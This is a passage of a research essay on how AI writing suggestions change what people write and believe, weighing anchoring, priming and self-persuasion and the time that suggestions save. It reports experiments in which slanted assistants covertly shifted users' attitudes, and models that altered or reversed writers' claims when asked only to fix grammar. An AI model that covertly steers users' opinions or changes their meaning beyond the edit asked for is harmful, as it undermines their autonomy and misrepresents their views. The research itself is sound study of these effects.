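Sentence-structure priming predicts a difference between word and sentence suggestions more clearly than anchoring does, because a single word usually has no structure to copy. It could also make texts more like the suggestions without changing the writer's ideas. The film reviewer who borrowed only the pattern of a suggested list may be an example. This kind of priming may also explain part of Welzel and Vincent's result, in which structure moved towards the AI text but meaning did not move significantly.

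The evidence that priming changes opinions is much weaker. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which photographs containing an American flag had made people's political answers more conservative. The original effect was 0.50 standard deviations, and theirs was 0.03. They also repeated an experiment in which a faint picture of banknotes had made people more supportive of the existing social system. The original effect was 0.80 standard deviations, and theirs was −0.02.

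Given these failures, evidence that priming works for grammar isn't enough to show that it explains a shift in attitudes. Suggestions could still affect opinions, since a writer reads a suggestion and decides what to do with it, whereas the flags and banknotes were in the background.

### Whether a suggestion is a default

A default is what people get if they do nothing. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies.

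Bhat and colleagues suggest that a default effect may explain why writers accept so much suggested text, and one participant said that suggestions were "more like a default". Strictly, suggestions are not defaults, because a writer who does nothing gets no extra text.

Satisficing, another of the researchers' proposals, fits better. A writer who satisfices takes the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On this account, length matters because composing a sentence takes more effort than typing a word, so a writer gains more by settling for a suggested sentence. But satisficing explains only why people accept text, not why a suggested topic might turn up in sentences they write themselves.

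### What each explanation predicts

Several entries in the table are inferences from experiments that had nothing to do with text completion. The last row shows results from writing.

| Explanation | Survives rejection? | Grows with length? | Fades if the writer plans first? | Reaches opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Yes | Only if the longer text takes a position | Probably | Possibly |
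| Design fixation | Yes, though specific warnings help | Perhaps, with more detail | Unclear | No prediction |
| Part-list cueing | Yes | With the number of ideas | Yes, if she writes her ideas down | Only through forgotten arguments |
| Sentence-structure priming | Yes | Yes, from a word to a phrase or sentence | Not much | No |
| Defaults or satisficing | No | Yes, as more effort is saved | Probably | No |
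| *Writing results* | *Apparently, for topics* | *Yes, for wording, in one small experiment* | *Yes, for ideas from a separate panel* | *Yes, with an opinionated assistant* |

Anchoring fits the last row fairly well, but so do combinations of the other explanations. Bhat and colleagues found suggested topics in text that writers wrote themselves. Fixation or part-list cueing could account for this, unless the writers had raised those topics before they were suggested. Arnold and colleagues found that phrase suggestions changed wording more than single-word suggestions did. This helps even less in choosing between explanations, because satisficing and sentence-structure priming would produce the same result even if nobody's ideas had changed.

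Measuring writers' opinions would separate the explanations better, since most of them predict no direct effect on opinions. But a change in opinion would not establish anchoring. In the classic anchoring experiments, people give an estimate seconds after seeing a number and never have to defend that number. A writer who accepts a suggested claim and then adds reasons for it has argued for it herself, so she could have persuaded herself without any anchoring.

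## From the sentences written to the opinions held

Self-persuasion happens when people come to believe a position because they have stated or argued for it. Through this process, an AI suggestion could still influence writers' opinions after they finish the text.

### How arguing for something changes minds

Psychologists have studied self-persuasion since the 1950s, usually by having people argue for something they oppose. Students might write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, for example, and then report their own opinion, which tends to shift towards the essay's position. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour contradicts their beliefs. Students who have argued for higher fees can relieve that discomfort by deciding that higher fees aren't so bad. The theory predicts a larger shift among students who felt free to refuse,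 because those who had no choice already have an excuse for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that prediction with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They instructed one group to write an essay against their own opinion, reminded a second group that writing the same essay was voluntary, and had a third write a neutral essay. Arguing against their own opinion changed participants' attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay, but stressing that they could refuse made no significant difference. The 1983 experiment the researchers were replicating had reported a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people per group. Writing an argument for a position does seem to shift attitudes, but dissonance is a doubtful explanation.

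The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and they rated its chances of winning in the other rooms more highly. Both differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The way debaters split money between charities showed only weak signs of a shift. On average, the effects were about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies.

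These debaters had not yet argued aloud, so preparing the case was enough to produce the effect. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of it to debaters working harder on arguments for their own side. A writer who accepts a finished argument from a sentence-completion tool skips some of that work. She is more like a debater if she accepts a claim and then looks for reasons to support it, as one of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did.

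### The first large test

In a 2018 study, slanted phrases did not significantly change how 38 people rated restaurants after reviewing them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, reported the first large test of effects on attitudes. In an imitation Reddit discussion, 1,506 people in the United States replied to a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others used either the positive or the critical assistant. Bhat's team later reanalysed the logs from this experiment.

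Other people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society, and those whose assistant criticized it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Measured in standard deviations, the writers' attitudes moved about 40% as far as their posts did. In the survey after the writing task, 35% of the unaided writers called social media good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. That shift was 0.22 standard deviations, and the assistant that criticized social media shifted attitudes by 0.19.

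Some participants probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner. Posts that took less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, but those that took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Haste therefore explains only part of the effect on the text.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the discussion, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistants affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, presumably because some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. People might also have been trying to please the researchers, but only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

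### Two experiments on divisive issues

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) improved on this design. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some participants wrote unaided. Others could press Tab to accept inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

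Participants rated their opinion from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had written with the assistant answered almost half a point closer to its side than the unaided writers. That average could mean that about half of them moved one step, such as from "not sure" to 4. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which would be ordinary for a divisive question, the shift would be about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly twice the shift in 2023.

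In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant offered both a position and a reason for it, suggesting that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

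The researchers had surveyed these participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while the unaided writers did not move. Writing an essay on the topic therefore can't have caused the shift by itself.

About 30% of the participants who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its text. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also includes people who used no suggested text among those whose attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci's own wording is more ambiguous. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average shifted when those participants were counted. If their attitudes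 had not shifted at all, the other participants would have had to shift by about 0.7 points to produce an average shift of half a point.

If people who accepted none of the assistant's text still shifted towards its side, the result is stronger than it first appears. They chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the average unaided writer. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing in 2026 probably started out further from its side than average. That would make a shift towards it harder to detect.

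Most participants did not notice the slant. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. In the 2023 study, only 30% of the people whose opinion the assistant contradicted, and 10% of those it agreed with, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Some of the people who denied being influenced may have been right, because the average can shift by half a point even if many people do not change their opinion at all.

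### Reading the arguments or writing with them

Reading a good argument for standardised testing may make people like it more, even if they write nothing. The researchers used the group that read a list to test whether this explained the shift in attitudes. The assistant shifted attitudes more than the list did, and the researchers conclude that it works partly by leading people to include its viewpoints in their own writing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, they concluded more cautiously that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect.

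The cautious conclusion is easier to defend because the two groups differed in several ways. People with the list read the arguments before they started writing. People with the assistant saw them while writing, in sentences worded to continue their own, and may have read them more often or more carefully. The list readers also wrote an essay, so they too could persuade themselves by using the arguments. The study therefore compared getting arguments before writing with getting them during it. To isolate the effect of accepting text, researchers could show the same sentences at the same moments beside the essay, with no way to insert them.

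Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism, but named three possible ones. The first is cognitive dissonance. The second is self-perception, in which people infer their opinion from what they have written. The third is biased scanning, in which arguments for one side come to mind more easily because the writer has just been thinking about them.

In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, instructed essays shifted attitudes about as much as voluntary ones. This counts against dissonance and, to some extent, against self-perception, since a student told to write an essay has little reason to treat it as evidence of what she believes. Biased scanning fits the result better. It also fits the debaters, who prepared arguments for a side they had not chosen, and it could explain a shift in people who accepted no suggestions, since a writer has to think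 about a sentence to reject it. But biased scanning closely resembles the selective-recall account of anchoring, which has done poorly in recent tests.

The 2023 posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and the gap did not widen as people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant's arguments did not gradually convince anyone. However, accepted suggestions would tilt a post from the start whatever the writer believed, so the pattern is weak evidence of when the writer's opinion changed.

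### Warnings

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some people before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift. The team had expected the early warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

Biased scanning would explain why the warnings failed, since learning that an argument came from a biased source doesn't remove the argument from memory. The warnings also make it less likely that participants were just trying to please the researchers. People who had been told about the bias had good reason to show that it hadn't affected them, but their answers still shifted.

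The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warnings. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly between unaided writing, the assistant alone and the two kinds of warning, each group had about 270 people. A one-fifth reduction in the shift would be hard to detect in groups of that size. A general warning also leaves the writer to work out which suggestions are slanted and how. In the research on design fixation, telling people exactly which faults to avoid reduced copying. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the suggestion.

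### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

In all these experiments, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for one side. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that the models in real products will usually be less opinionated. A critic could reasonably say that the experiments show the effect of propaganda delivered through autocomplete, but little about how Gmail's suggestions affect opinions.

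The best reply comes from a study of an assistant with no such instructions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

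The model's suggestions were Western by default. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context.

The researchers represented each text as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the Indian texts were to the American ones on the same topic. The average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. To find out which group's writing had changed, they compared each country's aided texts with the other's unaided ones. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12, a shift the researchers call negligible. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent,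 although each text appears in dozens of pairs, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

A second analysis supports this. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right for 90.6% of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which had few cultural references that could identify the author, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions.

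The texts also lost some detail. One Indian participant writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one with suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject is weaker. Of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of the 24 without, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such small groups.

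So an ordinary model can steer wording and some content with fairly short suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and leaving Laxmi out of an essay presumably does not mean a writer has stopped worshipping her.

Ordinary models are also biased on political questions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to draft or improve posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

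Models differ, however, in how often their responses take a side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 neutrally worded issues from the Swedish election. Most of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the issues. Most of Grok's argued only in favour of the proposal on 50, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38. Because the proposals came from across the political spectrum, these counts don't show whether a model leans left or right.

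A model can also exaggerate the opinion the writer already has. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write political paragraphs, then edit versions that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had produced from their ratings, notes or own text. Readers who didn't know which version was which judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. In a follow-up, pop-up messages about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text, much like the warnings in the 2026 attitude experiment.

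If self-persuasion also works here, an assistant like this might strengthen people's existing opinions rather than change them. This is speculation, because Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers changed their minds. The attitude shifts reported in 2023 and 2026 are better evidence of how long suggestions designed to persuade can affect opinions than of how Smart Compose affects its users.

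### How long the shift lasts

Neither attitude study followed people beyond the short term. In the second 2026 experiment, weeks passed between the first survey and the essay, but the final survey came after the essay, so the delay is no evidence that the shift lasted. Jakesch and colleagues thought the 2023 shift was "likely transient". They later contacted their participants only to explain the experiment and ask for comments.

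The debating competitions offer a little evidence about how long such shifts last. The debaters' shift was about the same size after an hour in which they heard the other side's arguments. An hour is a longer delay than in a survey given at the end of an essay, but it is still short, and the debaters spent it defending their side in public.

A single short essay may also be a poor guide to years of daily use. The effects of repeated suggestions could add up, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions, and the experiments can't show which.

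Even a brief shift can have lasting consequences if the writer sends the text. If a suggestion turns the resident against the closure, she may support it again by the weekend, but her neighbours will have read that it would hurt the shops. Tsirtsis and colleagues model what could happen when an AI edits everyone's posts. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and she repeatedly updates it by averaging her original opinion with the opinions in other people's edited posts. In the simplest case, everyone starts at $x_0$ and gives that original opinion a weight of $\lambda$. The AI changes a post from $x$ to $mx + (1-m)\nu$, pulling it towards the AI's own neutral point $\nu$. Opinions then settle at

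$$x^* = \frac{\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)(1-m)\nu}{1-(1-\lambda)m}$$

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, $m$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. One edit moves a post by only 0.02, but opinions settle almost 0.06 above where they started because people keep reacting to each other's edited posts. These figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that the same AI edits every post.

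### Long suggestions compared with none

No group in the 2023 or 2026 experiments received word predictions, so the results show that long, slanted suggestions can shift attitudes, but not that their length causes the shift. Jakesch and colleagues note that a keyboard suggesting only single words might influence writers differently.

The 2026 suggestions, at about 24 words, were probably somewhat shorter than the two or more sentences that people saw in 2023, yet the shift in opinion appears to have been larger. The studies also used different topics, models and survey scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether short or long suggestions have more influence.

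The explanations also predict different effects of length. If people change their minds because of the arguments they read, longer suggestions should have more influence, since a sentence has room for a reason and a word usually doesn't. If people persuade themselves, a single word might sometimes be enough to change their minds. A resident who has typed "Closing the high street to cars would" and accepts "hurt" has to work out for herself who would be hurt and why, much as the debaters had to build a case for the side they were given. A full sentence gives her the reason, and she may think about it less.

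She would have to accept "hurt" first, and if she supports the closure she will probably keep typing. One-word suggestions did change the sex of the doctor in people's stories, but few of those writers probably cared whether the doctor was a man or a woman. No published experiment appears to have suggested slanted single words to people writing about an issue they care about and then asked what they believe.

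## What longer suggestions save and what they cost

The strongest defence of long suggestions starts from the fact that people turn on sentence completion to get through their email, and few want a new opinion from it. Much of what people write at work is routine, and a suggestion that confirms a meeting contains no opinion that could sway the writer. The help is worth more when writing is hard. Someone writing in her third language gets an idiomatic phrase, and someone who types with her eyes avoids dozens of slow selections. A writer may also be glad when the tool reminds her of a point she had missed. On this view, a slight influence on what people write is acceptable because the tool saves them so much effort.

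That defence depends on how large the saving is, and for time at least, published models of typing give a way to estimate it.

### The time account for one word

*Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models* (Kristensson and Müllners, 2021) simulates a phone user who copies messages using word prediction. In the simulation, each key press takes 0.26 seconds and each look at the predictions takes 0.45 seconds, based on earlier research on tapping and choosing.

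Suppose the user looks at the predictions when $r$ letters of a word remain, and the right word is there with probability $p$. Tapping it replaces the remaining letters and also enters the space, so the tap itself costs nothing extra. On average, one look saves this many seconds:

$$0.26\,p\,r - 0.45$$

After typing the first three letters of "business", a user would need 1.30 seconds to type the other five. Under the best strategy in the simulation, 63% of looks at the predictions found the right word. At that rate, a look saves about 0.37 seconds on average. For "that", with two letters left, a look saves only 0.07 seconds even if the right word is certain to be there, and at 63% the user loses an average of 0.12 seconds.

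Over a set of real mobile emails, word prediction changed the simulated user's typing speed by between −8.8 and +2.9 words per minute, depending only on when the user looked at the predictions. The best strategy was to ignore predictions for words of fewer than six letters and to type the first three letters of longer words before looking. It saved only 9.4% of keystrokes and raised speed by roughly 6%, from about 46 words per minute without predictions. Some strategies saved more than 40% of keystrokes but were still slower than typing everything out, so a count of characters saved, such as Google's billion a week, is a poor measure of time saved.

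In the caption experiment, slow typists gained the most speed from suggestions. This fits Kristensson and Müllners' model, since a slow typist saves more time on every letter she skips, though they don't claim to predict how real people behave.

### The time account for a twelve-word sentence

Yang and Kristensson (2023), in *Imperfect Surrogate Users*, extended the model to whole sentences. They assumed that checking a suggested sentence takes 0.45 seconds per word. Typing researchers count a word as five characters including the space, so typing a twelve-word sentence takes 60 key presses, or 15.6 seconds. Accepting the sentence as a suggestion takes one key press, which saves 15.3 seconds of typing. Checking it takes 5.4 seconds, so the writer saves about ten seconds overall, more than any single-word suggestion could save her.

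If she rejects the sentence, she has lost 5.4 seconds. Let $a$ be the share of suggested sentences that she accepts after reading them. Her average saving in seconds is

$$15.3\,a - 5.4$$

which is positive only if she accepts more than about 35% of them. The threshold for a five-word phrase is almost the same, 36%, because each extra word adds to both the typing time and the reading time. But the chance of an exact match falls steeply with length, as the earlier calculation showed, so a writer who insists on her own words will almost never reach 35% with a twelve-word sentence.

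The table shows what happens as she relaxes that standard. The shares are illustrative. The first is generous for a sentence of this length, and the last is roughly the rate at which the essay writers in Padmakumar and He's study accepted suggestions they had asked for. Changing a word takes twelve key presses: two to reach it, five to delete it and five to type the new one.

| What the writer accepts | Share accepted | Average saving per sentence read |
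|---|---|---|
| Only the exact words she had in mind | 1% | −5.2 seconds |
| Her own point, with two words changed afterwards | 40% | −1.8 seconds |
| Her own point, in whatever wording appears | 40% | +0.7 seconds |
| Any sentence she agrees with | 70% | +5.3 seconds |

On these assumptions, sentence completion saves a writer substantial time only if she accepts sentences she would not have written, and those are the sentences that can steer her thinking. It is therefore hard to defend long suggestions as merely a way to save typing, because a writer who used them only for that would usually lose time.

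However, a writer doesn't have to read a bad suggestion to the end. If she sees after two words that a sentence isn't what she wants, rejecting it takes her 0.9 seconds, and she needs to accept only about 8% of suggestions to save time overall. This works well for stock sentences such as "Let me know if you have any questions", which she can recognise at a glance.

People may also read faster than the model assumes. Yang and Kristensson logged eight able-bodied people as they copied 100 short sentences on a tablet. For the six with recorded times, checking sentence predictions took about 1.5 seconds on average, or less than 0.3 seconds per word. Checking word predictions took about 0.8 seconds, though, nearly twice the assumed time. These people also already knew what sentence they wanted, and checking a suggestion against a given sentence is easier than deciding whether you would like to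 say it.

The same logs give reason for caution about simulated savings in general. For one participant, the model that assumed no human error predicted 48 words per minute, but the participant actually wrote 27. By the paper's measure, six of the eight participants pressed more keys with predictions than they would have needed without them.

The model also leaves out thinking time, because people who copy text don't have to decide what to say. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, people writing without suggestions took 196 seconds to write an email of about 44 words. At 0.26 seconds per key, typing it would take less than a minute. They spent the rest of the time reading the task, planning, choosing words and revising, and a long suggestion could shorten some of that. The argument from convenience is most likely to succeed here, though the 2023 opinionated assistant saved people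 only 7.5% of their time.

### Writing in a second language

Of the 156 people in that email experiment, 93 were not native English speakers. Each participant wrote four short emails, such as birthday wishes to a boss or a request to a former colleague for a job reference. The number of phrases suggested was different for each email, ranging from none to six. The phrases were up to four words long and appeared at the cursor a quarter of a second after the last key press.

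When offered one phrase, non-native writers took 215 seconds per email, compared with 234 without suggestions, while native writers took 148, compared with 140. This difference between the groups is plausible but was not statistically significant. Longer lists slowed people down, with the average email across both groups taking 188 seconds with one phrase, 209 with three and 247 with six. Choosing from six phrases took 5.5 seconds, slightly longer than typing four words at the speed assumed above.

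Non-native writers nevertheless used the suggestions more, taking about 21 words per email from them, compared with 14 for native writers. Showing more phrases also raised their acceptance rate more than it raised that of native writers. They were more likely to say they had used words they would not have used on their own, and they felt less like the author, although writers in both groups typically still said they were the author.

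For a second-language writer, then, the help and the influence are partly the same thing, because she wants a phrase she couldn't have produced herself. Suggestions change her wording, but so does a dictionary, and that isn't a reason to object to either.

The objection has more force when a suggestion replaces something the writer could have said well without it. In one task, participants played a recruiter confirming an interview with a candidate they had just spoken to on the phone. Phrases that mentioned the call, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common in emails written without suggestions. Phrases from "let me know if you have any questions" were 3 to 10 times as common in emails written with them. Buschek and colleagues looked for the largest contrasts, so these examples exaggerate the typical effect. The counts also mix native and non-native writers, but leaving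 out the phone call doesn't improve either group's English.

Writers don't necessarily want long suggestions either. In a pilot with 30 people, most of them fluent in English but not all native speakers, participants could set the suggestion length to as many as 15 words. Their median preference afterwards was three words, though the default of four may have influenced that choice.

### When every keystroke is hard

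The balance between time saved and time spent changes most for people with motor impairments. Yang and Kristensson simulated a user who needs 0.60 seconds to press each key and 1.20 seconds to check a word prediction, based on research on people with spinal cord injuries. Without predictions, the user would type 20 words per minute. Sentence prediction added at most 8.6 words per minute, compared with at most 4.5 for word prediction and 9.6 for both together.

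Those gains assume that writers find the right sentence 44% of the time they look at the sentence predictions. The researchers measured that rate on an existing communication aid with short everyday sentences averaging five words, so it would be far too high for an essay. When they added typing errors, interruptions and missed predictions to the simulation, the best strategies gained only 3 to 5 words per minute.

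The simulation probably understates the benefit in one respect. It assumes the user reads suggested sentences at 1.20 seconds per word, a figure from people who were new to word-prediction lists. But an injury that slows someone's hands may not slow her reading. If she read as fast as the tablet users did, accepting a twelve-word sentence would save her about 32 seconds, and suggestions would be worth reading if she accepted just one in ten. She could then be selective about what she accepts and still save time, which a fast typist can't.

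Typing is slower still for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who select letters on a screen with their eyes. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, which uses a language model to expand heavily abbreviated sentences. In simulations, it saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. A pilot with 19 people without disabilities found similar savings in movement but little change in speed. An earlier version of the paper, *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users* (2023), reports that two people with ALS typed 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with conventional suggestions, after practising on 20 to 50 phrases. This is a very small sample, but a gain of that size would matter a great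 deal to anyone who speaks through a keyboard.

SpeakFaster matters to the steering argument because the user must have a sentence in mind before she can abbreviate it. The expansion may contain a wrong word, which she may accept to save effort, but it can't easily influence her opinion while she is still deciding what to say. A system can therefore offer a whole sentence and keep most of the saving in effort without suggesting an idea before the writer has formed her own.

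For these users, comparisons with unaided writing can also mislead. Someone who needs several minutes to write a sentence may cut it short or leave it out, so her unaided text is a poor guide to what she wanted to say. A suggestion that moves her away from that text may bring her closer to what she meant. The benefit of long suggestions is less clear for a writer with dyslexia, because they save her some spelling but give her more to read.

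### From a sentence to a full draft

If suggesting a sentence saves more than suggesting a word, suggesting a whole message might save even more. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, by Liye Fu and colleagues, tested this with 120 people who acted as a legislator's staff. Each answered three letters from constituents on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-3 for five sentences at a time, and a third could press a button that loaded a full draft into the editor. Other people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were.

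| | Unaided | Sentences | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three replies | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Share of the text from GPT-3 | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Readers' rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The full draft halved the time and produced the replies that readers liked best. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time. The replies written with them were also shorter, so people spent more time per word than those writing unaided, about 3.5 seconds compared with 2.8.

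The time spent choosing among five suggestions explains much of this. Choosing took nearly four of the sixteen minutes, or about 12 seconds per request and 23 seconds per accepted sentence. Fu and colleagues capped the suggestions at about 15 words, which would take around 20 seconds to type. A single inline completion would be quicker to judge than a list of five, so the result doesn't show that every form of sentence completion wastes time.

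People given a full draft were more satisfied with the help, while those given sentences felt more strongly that they had written the emails. But the two kinds of suggestion differed in context as well as length. GPT-3 received the whole letter when it wrote a draft, but only a highlighted sentence or the last few words of the reply when it suggested a sentence. The missing context may be part of why some participants found the sentences repetitive or impersonal.

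*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) compared sentence and paragraph suggestions in a task that asked writers for their own argument. The researchers recruited 131 people through a large American university's health system and watched them write over Zoom. Each person wrote three essays of at least 250 words: one unaided, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. Pressing Tab brought up five options from GPT-3, each up to about 20 words long for sentences and 110 for paragraphs. The table gives the average differences from unaided writing. Influence was measured by asking people how far the AI's text had influenced their opinion on the topic.

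| Measure | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 7 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Speed | No clear change | Nearly a fifth faster |
| Satisfaction with the essay, from 1 to 20 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Ownership, from 1 to 20 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Influence on opinion, from 1 to 20 | +5.1 | +5.9 |

Dhillon and colleagues say in their abstract only that sentence suggestions did not significantly improve quality, but their results show that quality fell significantly. They think isolated sentences interrupted people's thinking and fragmented their arguments, whereas a paragraph gave people a structure to adapt. Paragraph suggestions helped people who don't write regularly the most, by about half a point, and had no measurable benefit for professionals.

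The order of the tasks may have favored paragraphs, with practice explaining some of the gap between −0.29 and +0.18. In the experiment's three sequences, the paragraph task came either first or straight after the sentence task, so people often had practice with the tool before they saw paragraphs. They never did the sentence task straight after the paragraph task. The researchers found that quality rose when people moved from sentences to paragraphs, and suggested that people had learned from the sentence task.

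The two experiments had different results for satisfaction. Fu's participants liked having a full draft, while Dhillon's were less satisfied with their essays whenever they had help. Fu's participants were asked about the suggestions and Dhillon's about the finished text, but the tasks probably matter as well. Someone arguing for her own view has more reason to want the words to be hers than a staff member answering letters on a politician's behalf.

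### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of their text or none of it, and 27 relied on it heavily.

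Another model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they reported about as much satisfaction with their essays, and about as much struggle in writing them, as the unaided writers did.

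The experiment randomised access to the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have relied on it most, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use. The result does fit the models' usual output, since GPT also gave neutral or ambivalent answers on most of the Swedish election issues.

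A second part of the study doesn't depend on which writers chose to use a model. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had three models revise them using a human expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, and all moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

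These are revisions of whole essays, so they show how much a model can change when it can edit everything, including parts the writer had already settled. A sentence completion adds text at the cursor and doesn't change the earlier sentences.

### Whether influence keeps growing with length

In Fu's experiment, the AI's share of the text grew with the length of the suggestions, from half with sentences to three quarters with full drafts. If steering means only that the text ends up closer to the suggestion, full drafts almost certainly steer more than sentences do.

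Opinions may follow a different pattern. In Dhillon's experiment, paragraph suggestions could be five times as long as sentence suggestions, but people reported only slightly more influence on their opinion, 5.9 compared with 5.1. Each estimate has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could be noise. People's sense of ownership fell clearly further with paragraph suggestions than with sentence suggestions.

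One explanation is that people treat a full draft as someone else's work. A writer who presses "Generate" knows where the text came from and reads it as an editor would. A completion at the cursor continues a sentence she has already started, and a day later she may not remember which half she wrote. If people come to believe things partly because they see themselves saying them, a completed sentence could change her mind more than a generated page would. The legislator's assistant who sends a generated draft about health insurance has little reason to conclude that she agrees with it.

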